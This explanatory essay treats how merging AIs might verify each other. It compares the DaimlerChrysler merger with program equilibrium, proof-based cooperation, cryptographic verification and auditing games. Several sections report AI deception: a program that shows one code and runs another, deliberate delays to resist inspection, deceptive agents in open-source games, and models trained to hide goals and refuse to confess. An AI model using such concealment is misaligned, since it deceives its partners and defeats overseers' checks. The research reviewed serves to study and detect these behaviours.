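| Divide the result | Share exchange ratio | Weights |
| Protect themselves if the deal fails | Closing conditions, escrow | Fallback |
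| Fix what the new entity is for | Charter and governance terms | Joint goal |

In due diligence, each company examines the other's accounts, contracts and debts before committing itself. This covers what the other company has, but no accountant can predict what a company will do, because that depends on decisions its managers haven't made yet. Dai's inspection covers what the joint AI will do, which is what the parties most want to know.

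The share exchange ratio sets how many shares in the new company shareholders get for each old share. When Daimler-Benz, the German maker of Mercedes cars, and the American carmaker Chrysler agreed to merge in May 1998, they set it at 0.547 new shares for each Chrysler share and 1 for each Daimler-Benz share. According to DieselNet's *Daimler-Benz and Chrysler sign merger agreement*, this would give Chrysler's shareholders about 43% of the company, and the ratio would later change to reflect a special payout and an issue of capital by Daimler-Benz. By August the Chrysler ratio had risen by 14%, to 0.6235, but Chrysler's shareholders still ended up with about 42% of the company.

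The exchange ratio means little by itself because it depends on how many shares each company has and what each share is worth. The weights in a joint AI likewise depend on the scale of each party's utility function. Daimler-Benz and Chrysler's *Business Combination Agreement* (1998) contains a clause to protect the ratio from dilution, which a company could cause by issuing extra shares before the merger. An AI that multiplied all its utilities by ten after the parties had fixed the weights would gain a similar advantage, so the parties would need a similar clause. The parties to a merger must also negotiate the ratio. *Daimler-Benz A.G* (2017), a teaching case about the Chrysler talks, has students value both firms and then bargain with a counterpart.

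Closing conditions protect each company until the exchange takes place. Under Daimler-Benz, Chrysler and Tracinda's *Stockholder Agreement* (1998), shares would be exchanged only after both companies' shareholders had approved the exchange and the parties had met certain other conditions. Terms could also depend on later events. According to a company statement carried by The Auto Channel (1998), Daimler-Benz shareholders would receive 1.005 new shares instead of 1 if holders of at least 90% of the stock accepted the offer. The Auto Channel later reported that more than 98% had accepted. In other deals, a neutral escrow agent holds money or shares until both sides have met their obligations.

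If a merger's conditions fail, each company can fall back on carrying on alone, and an AI in Dai's model has a fallback too. The two cases differ in enforcement, since companies rely on courts, regulators and escrow agents, while the AIs' machines would check by themselves whether the other party had transferred its resources.

A company's charter and governance terms correspond to the joint AI's goal, but the two procedures differ here. Daimler-Benz and Chrysler agreed that the new company's governance would reflect a "merger of equals". They specified two headquarters, two chief executives for three years, and a management board of 18, with 8 members from each side and 2 more from Daimler-Benz's other businesses. These terms settled who would sit on the board but could not settle what those people would want. By contrast, the joint AI's goal is what it wants, provided the parties' checks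 are good enough.

### DaimlerChrysler

In their joint merger announcement, Daimler-Benz and Chrysler forecast benefits of $1.4 billion in 1999 and $3 billion a year within several years, and said they planned no plant closures or lay-offs (The Auto Channel, *Daimler-Benz and Chrysler Merge*, 1998). Chrysler's shareholders approved the merger with 97% of the vote, and it closed on 12 November 1998. Chrysler's shareholders received about 42% of the new company, DaimlerChrysler, and Daimler-Benz's shareholders received about 58%.

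The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Tracinda Corporation v. DaimlerChrysler AG* (2005) describes how Daimler-Benz and Chrysler reached their merger agreement. In February 1998, Chrysler's finance chief wrote down that Jürgen Schrempp, the head of Daimler-Benz, wanted only "a true merger, one management, one team, one Board". Chrysler had its own lawyers, bankers and accountants, and its board met at least seven times to discuss the talks. Its bankers compared the deal with sixteen others and, even for earlier "mergers of equals", listed one company as the acquirer and the other as the target.

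There were private interests on Chrysler's side too. An adviser to one large shareholder calculated that Robert Eaton, Chrysler's chief executive and main negotiator, stood to receive more than $110 million if the merger went through. Chrysler disclosed his stake to shareholders before the vote. An AI that bargained for itself would have no negotiator to pay, so it would not have to worry about a negotiator's loyalty.

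Chrysler's share of the management then shrank. According to *In Re* (2007), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, Chrysler's people held 8 of the 18 seats on the management board at first, and 5 of 14 about a year later. By the time of the trial, only one former Chrysler executive was left. In 2000 Schrempp told the *Financial Times* that having Chrysler as a division "was always the structure I wanted", and that Chrysler's side would have refused the deal if he had said so. He told *Barron's* that "in our minds we knew how we wanted to structure the company".

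Shareholders sued, arguing that they had approved a takeover without receiving the premium that a buyer normally pays for control. DW's *DaimlerChrysler Settles Merger Suit for $300 million* (2003) reports that the company called the claim completely without merit but settled because a jury might have disagreed. The $300 million settlement was about 1.4% of the $22 billion that one group of investors had sought, and the company expected insurers to cover $220 million of it, according to The Vindicator's *DaimlerChrysler agrees to pay $300M settlement*. A judge approved the settlement, which paid former Chrysler investors up to 48 cents a share, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge OKs Accord in DaimlerChrysler Suit* (2004).

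Tracinda, Kirk Kerkorian's investment company and once Chrysler's largest shareholder, refused to join the settlement. It claimed more than $1.35 billion, according to *Appeals Court Upholds DaimlerChrysler Verdict* (2007), a notice from Skadden, the law firm that defended DaimlerChrysler. Tracinda lost at trial in 2005 and on appeal in September 2007.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the merger documents had not misled anyone, because they described the board as "initial" and included a warning to shareholders that nothing in the agreement barred later changes. Since the documents contained no false statement, the judges did not need to consider what Schrempp had privately intended. The judges also saw a legal problem with a permanent quota. After the merger, no separate Chrysler existed to nominate anyone, and a fixed split might have stopped the supervisory board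 from choosing the managers who would serve shareholders best.

Schrempp's interviews support the view that code inspection would have exposed a hidden intention, but other facts in the judgment complicate that view. Managers from both companies thought a board of 18 was too large. Eaton retired early for personal reasons. When the board removed his successor at Chrysler after a quarterly loss of $500 million, most members agreed, including those from Chrysler. Kerkorian himself testified that he would not have minded a management team that left Daimler-Benz's people in control.

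If Schrempp meant what he told the newspapers, the case therefore contains two failures. First, Chrysler's negotiators could not tell what he wanted. Two AIs that could inspect the joint AI's goal would not need to know each other's private wishes, because neither AI would remain to act on them. Second, the parties signed an agreement whose central promise lasted only until someone changed the board. AIs could make the same mistake by agreeing to a joint AI whose program guaranteed equal treatment "initially". That AI would pass every inspection and then treat one party's goals as badly as the wording allowed.

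In May 2007, before the litigation had ended, DaimlerChrysler agreed to sell most of Chrysler to the private equity firm Cerberus for $7.4 billion, nine years after the $36 billion merger (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Chrysler shifts back to U.S. control*, 2007). It could do so because Chrysler still had its own brands, factories and staff. Two AIs that had shut down after handing everything to a joint AI could not separate in this way unless they had agreed beforehand how the joint AI should divide itself.

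## What programs can prove about one another

Chrysler's negotiators could not read Schrempp's intentions. Game theorists have studied the opposite case, in which each player is a program that can read all of the other's code before it acts. Their results show what inspection could achieve in principle if nothing about either program were hidden.

### Program games

Moshe Tennenholtz set out the idea of program equilibrium in 2004. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then makes its own player's move. The source-code game that cousin_it and Benja used to formalize Dai's conjecture works this way. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by replacing only their own program.

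The simplest program that sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma compares the other program's text with its own and cooperates only if the two match. (A standard trick lets a program reproduce its own text.) It defects against any other program, however generous. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this program back to papers from the 1980s and calls it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with a clique of exact copies.

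This equilibrium is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a comment, a note to human readers that the computer ignores. If one player adds a comment to its copy, the program works as before, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect. Two developers working separately would almost never produce the same text. They could give their programs a list of acceptable texts, but they would have to decide in advance which texts to include.

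### Predicting what a program will do

One improvement is to run the other program and see what it does. But if both programs start this way, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, and neither ever makes a move.

No general method can predict whether any given program will cooperate. Under Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A similar argument applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a checker always finished and always predicted correctly whether a program would cooperate. A player could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

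This rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A checker could still be right about many programs and answer "don't know" for the rest. A player that cooperates only on a "yes" would be safe, although it would sometimes turn down a good partner.

### Cooperating on proof

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program of this cautious kind, now known as DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks every string up to a fixed limit of k characters, looking for a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues had already studied FairBot, a version with no limit on proof length.

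Checking a proof is mechanical because each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. If the axioms are true and the rules never derive a false statement from true ones, then everything the system proves is true. DupocBot therefore never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Its mirror image, CupodBot, follows the rule "cooperate unless proof of defection". With a proof limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof that it defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds the proof and defects.

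When DupocBot meets another DupocBot, both cooperate if the budget is large enough. This result is harder to see because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. A proof that followed this chain would never end, so it seems that both searches must fail and both programs defect. When Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% predicted defection.

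### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a proof system can prove "if C is provable, then C is true" for some statement C, then it can also prove C. In symbols, the first statement is □C → C, where □C means "C is provable". A system that could prove □C → C for every statement would therefore prove every false statement too, even though this might seem like something a sensible system should be able to do.

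Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two FairBots, programs 1 and 2, which may have no code in common. Let A be the statement that program 1 cooperates with program 2, and B the statement that program 2 cooperates with program 1.

1. If B is provable, program 1 finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true.
2. If A is provable, program 2 finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true.
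4. The system can establish all this from the text of the two programs. It can therefore prove that "A and B" is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it can prove "A and B".

Both programs find their proofs and cooperate. The argument depends only on how the programs respond to proofs, so a stray comment in the code makes no difference. The programs can be written in different languages and even reason from somewhat different axioms.

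The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians have a standard way of constructing. For two DupocBots, the sentence, called Ψ, is "If this sentence is provable, then both programs cooperate." Suppose Ψ is provable. Then the system can also prove that Ψ is provable, by checking the proof. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs are searching for such a proof, so they find it and cooperate. This reasoning shows that if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate, which is Ψ itself. Ψ is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate. The endless chain never arises, because the self-referential sentence takes its place.

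This sketch ignores proof length, and a program with a budget could miss a proof that is too long. Critch and colleagues use a version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof length to guarantee cooperation for every budget above some threshold. They also describe a program that acts partly at random. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. If q is 0.95, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

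The same argument applies to CupodBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent defects and defects if it finds one, so when two CupodBots play each other, "both defect" is true if it is provable. With a large enough budget, they find the proof and defect. CupodBot therefore does worse against a copy of itself than DupocBot does, even though it looks like the more trusting program.

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could use DupocBot's rule. If two organisations each have a policy of cooperating once they know the other will, they could inspect each other's policies, culture and personnel, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would only trigger policies that both already had, and would not be a contract. But inspecting a company's culture is very different from reading a program's source code, so a company could adopt DupocBot's rule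 and still struggle to prove that it had.

### When a search fails

Critch and colleagues conjectured but could not prove that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, found a proof based on symmetry.

Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof about the two programs gives another valid proof of the same length, provided that the axioms treat the two words alike, as they do in the proof system Duclaux and colleagues built. The same exchange turns DupocBot's program into CupodBot's. So when the two meet, each searches for the proof the other is looking for, but with the two words exchanged, and their searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate with a program that defects, which it never does. Both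 searches therefore fail, and each program makes its default move. For every budget, DupocBot defects and gets 5, and CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

CupodBot cooperates here, and DupocBot would have cooperated too if it had found a proof of this. An AI that trusts others until it finds a reason not to may lose badly to one that requires proof, even though nobody designed either to exploit anyone.

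DupocBot finds no proof because CupodBot cooperates only when its own search fails, and proving that a search fails can take a longer proof than the search covers. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program called AntiBot. It looks for a proof that it will defect against a copy of itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it defects. If a proof that the search fails always fit within the search's length limit, AntiBot would have found it, because proving that its search fails also proves that it defects.

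Barasz and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to improve on FairBot, which cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone and so scores 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. Their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot would, but only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. To prove this, PrudentBot needs stronger axioms, which include the assumption that the ordinary axioms never lead to a contradiction. A program with a limited search budget can find that proof only if it is short enough, and whether it is depends on an unsolved problem in logic. Duclaux and colleagues compared 12 programs, and the outcomes of 9 of the 78 possible pairings depend on that problem.

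### Proofs that a computer has checked

This kind of reasoning is easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues set an exercise, marked as easy, about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They answered that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues showed that, given a large enough budget, it defects against every opponent. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. A proof that the program defects would therefore also prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", which would make the program defect. So "the program defects" is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem the program finds a proof.

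Duclaux and colleagues guarded against such errors by writing their theory in Lean, a language in which a program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months and runs to about 159,000 lines. About 96,000 of them prove a single step covered only briefly above: when the system has a proof, it can also prove that it has one, and the length of this second proof does not grow too fast.

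The researchers wrote the definitions and decided what to prove, but AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code. Readers don't have to trust those agents, because Lean's kernel rejects any proof with a gap, but they do have to trust the kernel and an existing library of mathematical logic, as well as ten definitions that fix what counts as a program, a proof or a move. The kernel cannot check whether a definition captures what the researchers meant.

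### Searching and simulating

DupocBot's proof search, as described, is far too slow to use. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 characters, and a useful proof would be much longer than 100 characters. Duclaux and colleagues worked out mathematically what each of their proof-based programs would do, without running any of them.

The order of the search does not affect the result. Critch and colleagues point out that if the programs first try a ready-made proof of mutual cooperation, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. But somebody must already have found that proof, and it has to fit the details of both programs. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers it hopeless in practice to verify a program that an adversary has written. He recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's source code, and the top three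 ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) describes a way to make simulation work. With a small probability, ε, a program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one simulated program cooperates without starting a new one. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that move, so both of the original programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

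If ε is 0.05, the chain is 20 runs long on average. A constant defector would get 5 in one case out of 20 and 1 in the others, an average of 1.2, so a player facing this program does better by cooperating and getting 3. A smaller ε reduces what defectors gain but makes the chain longer, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times among the method's problems.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note that simulation avoids CliqueBot's fragility because it treats two programs the same if they act the same. They regard it as more practical than proof. But they add that Oesterheld's original method does not work in general for three or more players, and that even with two it sustains only some of the agreements that a program game allows. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022)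 shows that Oesterheld's simulation-based program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that this is an equilibrium.

These programs make cooperation possible but not certain, because none of them removes the bad equilibrium. If both players submit a program that always defects, each gets 1, and neither can get more by switching programs, because the other player's program will defect whatever code it reads.

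Duclaux and colleagues tested which outcome is more likely when successful programs spread. They took eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and the constant cooperator and defector. Mutual cooperation earned each program 2 and mutual defection earned each 0. When only one defected, it earned 3 and the other got −1. Programs met at random, and those that earned more than the average became more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. When the researchers added two programs that each defect against one particular rival, DupocBot or CupodBot, the share fell to 97.5%. This is encouraging, but two AIs that meet once don't go through the many rounds of trial and error that a population does.

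### How much each program has to see

Real AIs are unlikely to see each other's code in full, so Duclaux and colleagues also modelled partial transparency. In this version, a program receives a belief about the other program instead of its code. The belief assigns a probability to each of the eight programs the other might be. The program cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with is at least a set caution threshold.

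Suppose DupocBot assigns a 50% probability to facing another DupocBot, 35% to facing a constant cooperator and 15% to facing a constant defector. It would cooperate with either of the first two, which have a combined probability of 85%, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 0.9. The less cautious DupocBot is no longer guaranteed to be safe from exploitation, because it loses if the other program is the defector.

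The researchers generated the beliefs in two ways, treating programs as easy to confuse if they make similar moves in one and if their code looks similar in the other. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the other program that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so at a transparency of 0.48 the signal supplies 1.44 bits on average. The researchers tried 101 levels of transparency with each of nine levels of caution. For each of the six levels of caution they reported, the table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

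| Caution | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

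The bottom row partly reflects how the researchers built the beliefs. Anything short of full transparency leaves some probability on each of the eight programs, including the constant defector, so a program that requires certainty never has it. The thresholds also assume that programs cannot prove within their budgets that certain searches fail. If they can, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not above a single threshold. And an AI facing an unfamiliar design has no list of eight candidates. The experiments support the idea that cooperation can survive some uncertainty, but we can infer little about real AIs from the figures.

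What a player can see of the other's program matters, as well as how much it can see. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes any move it likes. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither chooses its program at random, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

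To prove this, suppose two programs cooperate in equilibrium, and one player replaces its program with a lookalike that defects. The other program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates, and the player who switched gets 5 instead of 3. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. This reasoning applies to each player separately, so cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fails if even one player can deviate undetected. That player will defect, and the other's best response is to defect too.

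The AI in Nisan's example showed its partner one program and ran another, and the partner had no way to detect the switch. Duclaux and colleagues give testing as another example of undetectable deviation. If a player sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, the program can do anything on every other input. Tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from real interactions.

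### A design that both AIs helped to write

Two AIs that plan to merge have an easier task than two strangers in a program game. Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, but the merging AIs choose what to build, and each can reject any design that comes without a proof. The AI that proposes a design can find the proof and attach it, so the other only has to check it. CliqueBot's fragility isn't a problem either, because the parties agree on the exact text before they send it to Dai's construction service. And since they inspect the joint AI before it runs, neither has to predict a rival that is also predicting it.

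Deciding what to prove is harder. The prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, and everyone knows what "cooperate" means. A joint AI has to pursue a mixture of two goals in situations neither party has foreseen, and someone has to define that in the language of the proof system. The proof shows only that the program fits the definition. An AI that understood such definitions better than its partner could propose one with a consequence the partner missed, just as Critch and colleagues missed what a program of a few lines would do. Both AIs would still find the proof valid. Helping to write the design gives each AI a chance to notice such a problem, but the weaker AI is less likely to do so.

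The parties would also want to know that the joint AI will never do certain things, such as abandon the agreed goal. If its program let it change its goal whenever it found a good enough argument, they would have to prove that it will never find one. Proving that a search will fail may take more computation than any reasonable limit allows, so the parties would do better to choose a design in which no argument can change the goal.

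Even a perfect proof applies only to the code that was examined. If either AI could install different code without the other noticing, the proof would protect nobody. The parties would have to rule this out by inspecting the machine itself, and if the machine runs a neural network, its code is mostly a very long list of numbers. Duclaux and colleagues call their own programs toys and say that much remains to be done to bridge the gap between these programs and large neural networks.

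## Whether one AI can check another in practice

Before two AIs give everything they own to a joint AI, they need to know whether the machine runs the code they agreed on, what that code will do, and what goal it pursues. Reading the code largely answers these questions for a program as short as DupocBot, but with a large neural network, an AI could answer one of them without making any progress on the others.

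### Why the weights do not show the goal

The code of a large language model is short. It tells a computer to multiply and add long lists of numbers in a fixed order. Models differ almost entirely in these numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through a great many small adjustments, each meant to make the network's outputs score slightly better on some measure. Nobody writes a goal into the network, so an inspector can't find one by reading the code.

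Suppose the forest AI and the astronomy AI train a joint network on 10,000 sample disputes over land, until it picks the option with the highest weighted sum every time. A network that always maximises the sum would pass, but so would one that maximises it on mountains no bigger than those in the samples and covers bigger ones in trees. With a complete copy of the flawed network, the astronomy AI could work out its answer to any question, but it would find the flaw only if it thought to ask about a mountain bigger than those in the samples.

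An AI can read billions of another network's weights quickly, but it has no reliable way to work out from them what that network is trying to achieve.

### Proving which code is running

Engineers have the best tools for the narrowest of these problems, establishing that a particular machine runs a particular program. One tool is remote attestation, which relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into a processor. When the machine loads a program, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with the key. The other party checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the program it has already read. This takes little computation because the processor hashes the program once and proves nothing about the individual steps the program carries out.

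The signature shows only that something holding the key signed the fingerprint. The parties have to trust that the chipmaker kept no copy of the key, that nobody has extracted it from the chip, and that the program in memory stays the same after the processor measures it. Dai wanted AIs to be able to enforce agreements without a trusted third party, but here the chipmaker is one. Two AIs could avoid relying on a chipmaker by making the chips themselves, but each would then have to watch the factory as well as the installation of the code.

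A cryptographic proof of computation relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The owner of a model publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from all the weights, which makes it practically impossible to substitute other weights later. For each answer, the owner supplies a proof that the committed weights, applied to this input, give this output. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. Two AIs that already have a joint design can run it themselves, so the technique would be more useful before the deal is done, when an AI wants to show what it runs without giving away its weights.

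These proofs take a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. The paper's own protocol needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a whole run and 12.44 milliseconds for the check. It is much faster because the prover reveals only the values along a path through the network instead of proving every step. Its proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and a single check could miss a fault off the path, so a cautious partner would want to repeat the check many times.

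*NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer, so that many computers can prove different layers at once. Each layer's proof is about 6.9 kB for networks up to 768 values wide, less than a fifth of the width of Llama-2-7B. As part of the check, the verifier compares the commitment with the model's announced identity. A valid proof therefore shows that the announced model gave this answer, but not that the model is trustworthy.

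For a merger, it would be more useful to have a proof of training, which is meant to show that a model's weights came from running a stated procedure on stated data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times from 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion weights to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, using a test passage of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The larger model has 104 times as many weights but took only 8.3 times as long. However, these figures cover only some of the operations, and *zkLLMPoT* estimates part of the time by interpolating between measurements. Committing to the weights seems to take a further 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for the largest model. At the same rate, a model with a trillion weights would take about a day and a half.

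That might be acceptable for something the parties do once. But even a perfect proof of training would show only that they ran the training they had agreed on. Either party could use it to catch a partner that had secretly added extra examples, but not to learn what goal the training had produced.

### Predicting what code will do

Programs used to be very bad at reading each other. In the 2013 tournament that Glass recalls, three programs that chose at random instead of reading their opponents' code beat 18 others. They scored 39, 38 and 36 points, according to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, and the winner defected 80% of the time.

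Luck had a large effect on the tournament results. Three entries were identical programs that always cooperated, and they scored 24, 28 and 26. When a commenter reran the tournament 100 times, each of the three averaged about 26, and two programs that nearly always defected moved to the top. The new leader cooperated only with the three identical programs. Against every other program it waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that tried to simulate it twice would probably run out of time and score nothing. An AI with something to hide could use the same approach to make itself slow to inspect.

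Contestants mostly blamed how hard it is to write a program that analyses other programs, and how little time they had spent on it. Language models have made this kind of analysis much easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked the models to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates, and checked the predictions by running the programs.

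Names and comments in code can reveal the answer, as when a class is called "TitForTat". The researchers therefore made a masked version of each program, without comments or meaningful class names, and an obfuscated version in which every name was a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88.0% of the masked programs and 84.2% of the obfuscated ones, so it evidently relied on the logic of the code and not just on names and comments.

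At 88.0% accuracy, o4-mini still misjudged about 29 of the 239 strategies. These were fairly small programs that their authors had published in a library for other researchers to use, and anyone could have found the right answers by running them for ten rounds. The models had more trouble predicting programs that sometimes act at random. Models have improved a great deal since o4-mini came out in April 2025, and a current one would probably do better on this test. It is much less certain that it would do as well on code that a rival had written to mislead it.

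Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other, using Kimi K2, a model whose weights are public. They gave the agents different instructions:

- Payoff-maximising agents simply tried to score as many points as possible.
- Cooperative agents tried to score well without deceiving or exploiting the opponent.
- Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent wherever this helped, including through the way they presented their code.

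A match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a new program, and the two programs played ten rounds. From the second stage on, each agent could read its opponent's program from the previous stage before writing a new one. Some matches used the prisoner's dilemma. The others used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points if its opponent takes one.

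All the agents generally scored best against a cooperative agent. The other agents took only moderate advantage of the cooperative ones, and deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the programs, it regularly labeled code as mainly meant to mislead only when deceptive agents had written it.

Programs examined their opponent's code most at the first stage. After that, the agents relied more on their record of how the opponent had played. Two AIs that merge have no such record of the joint AI, because it has never acted before, so they would depend on reading its code.

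The researchers then calculated what would happen in a large population if agents that scored above average became more common. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation may last in the prisoner's dilemma because reciprocal strategies like tit for tat are easy to write as programs, whereas the Coin Game also requires spatial planning. If they are right, readable code may support cooperation less well as tasks become more complicated, and managing the combined property of two AIs would be far more complicated than the Coin Game.

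The researchers didn't formally verify any of these programs. They say it is an open question whether code written by language models can pass machine-checked safety proofs. Each agent could read its opponent's program but couldn't inspect the opponent itself. Before coding, each agent described its strategy in ordinary language, and the opponent never saw this description.

### Strategies in plain English

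In Glass's open-strategy dictator game, published in August 2026, each player submits a short document in English, rather than code, explaining how it treats others. One player, the dictator, has 60 units of a resource and must either split it equally with the other player or take it all. A language model reads both documents and decides for the dictator by applying the dictator's document. Extra units are worth less the more a player has, so half the resource is worth 3.43 points and all of it 4.11. Sharing therefore gives the dictator 0.68 points less and the other player 3.43 points more.

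Each of nine strategies played against all nine, including itself, which required 81 decisions. A strategy called Mirror, which shares with any opponent that would share with it, won with a score of 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. Mirror did well because strategies that reward cooperators could identify it as one.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions. When Glass gave the same 81 pairs to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, they agreed with it on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. The disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy that is kind to exploiters deserves punishment. This agreement is high, but models with similar training could also share a misreading. In this game, a player that the judge mistakes for an exploiter loses 3.43, about five times the loss from sharing.

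Some of the agreement may also come from a shared inclination to cooperate. When two copies of Mirror meet, "both share" and "both take" fit the documents equally well. Glass thinks the judge probably chose sharing because whoever wrote such a strategy would have wanted that. Two AIs with a lot to lose would not want their merger to depend on a judge's charitable reading.

The game also leaves out the main danger for a merging AI, which is that the other AI will publish one strategy and follow another. This cannot happen in the game because the judge carries out the document it has just read. Glass points out that an investigator outside the game has to rely on behavioural tests, simulations and study of the system's internals, and that the system may be optimising how it appears under those tests.

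### Looking for a hidden goal

Researchers study that situation with auditing games. They train a model to have a behaviour or goal and conceal it, then see whether an investigator can discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game on a model with a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) adopts some of their methods and introduces a set of 56 models.

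Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, like flattery, show up in many ordinary answers, while others, like a secret loyalty to a country, appear only in particular situations. A secret loyalty is close to what a dishonest party to a merger might plant. The researchers taught half the models with documents that described the behaviour and half with conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using two methods, one milder and one more thorough.

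The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could always chat with the model it was investigating. The researchers also gave it different extra tools to compare how much each kind of access helped. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if one of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. The table gives some of the results.

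| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Share of successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model's guesses at what a user would say next | 53.2% |
| The model's answers when someone else had written their opening words | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
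| Answers given while the researchers pushed the network's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three successful tools all draw responses from the model in ways that its training against confession may not have covered. They worked only when a second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts. Without that help, they succeeded about as often as chat alone.

Access to the network's internals helped only a little. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training, tools that examine or alter internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could uncover good evidence without helping the investigating agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, could not separate the evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion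 from the right evidence.

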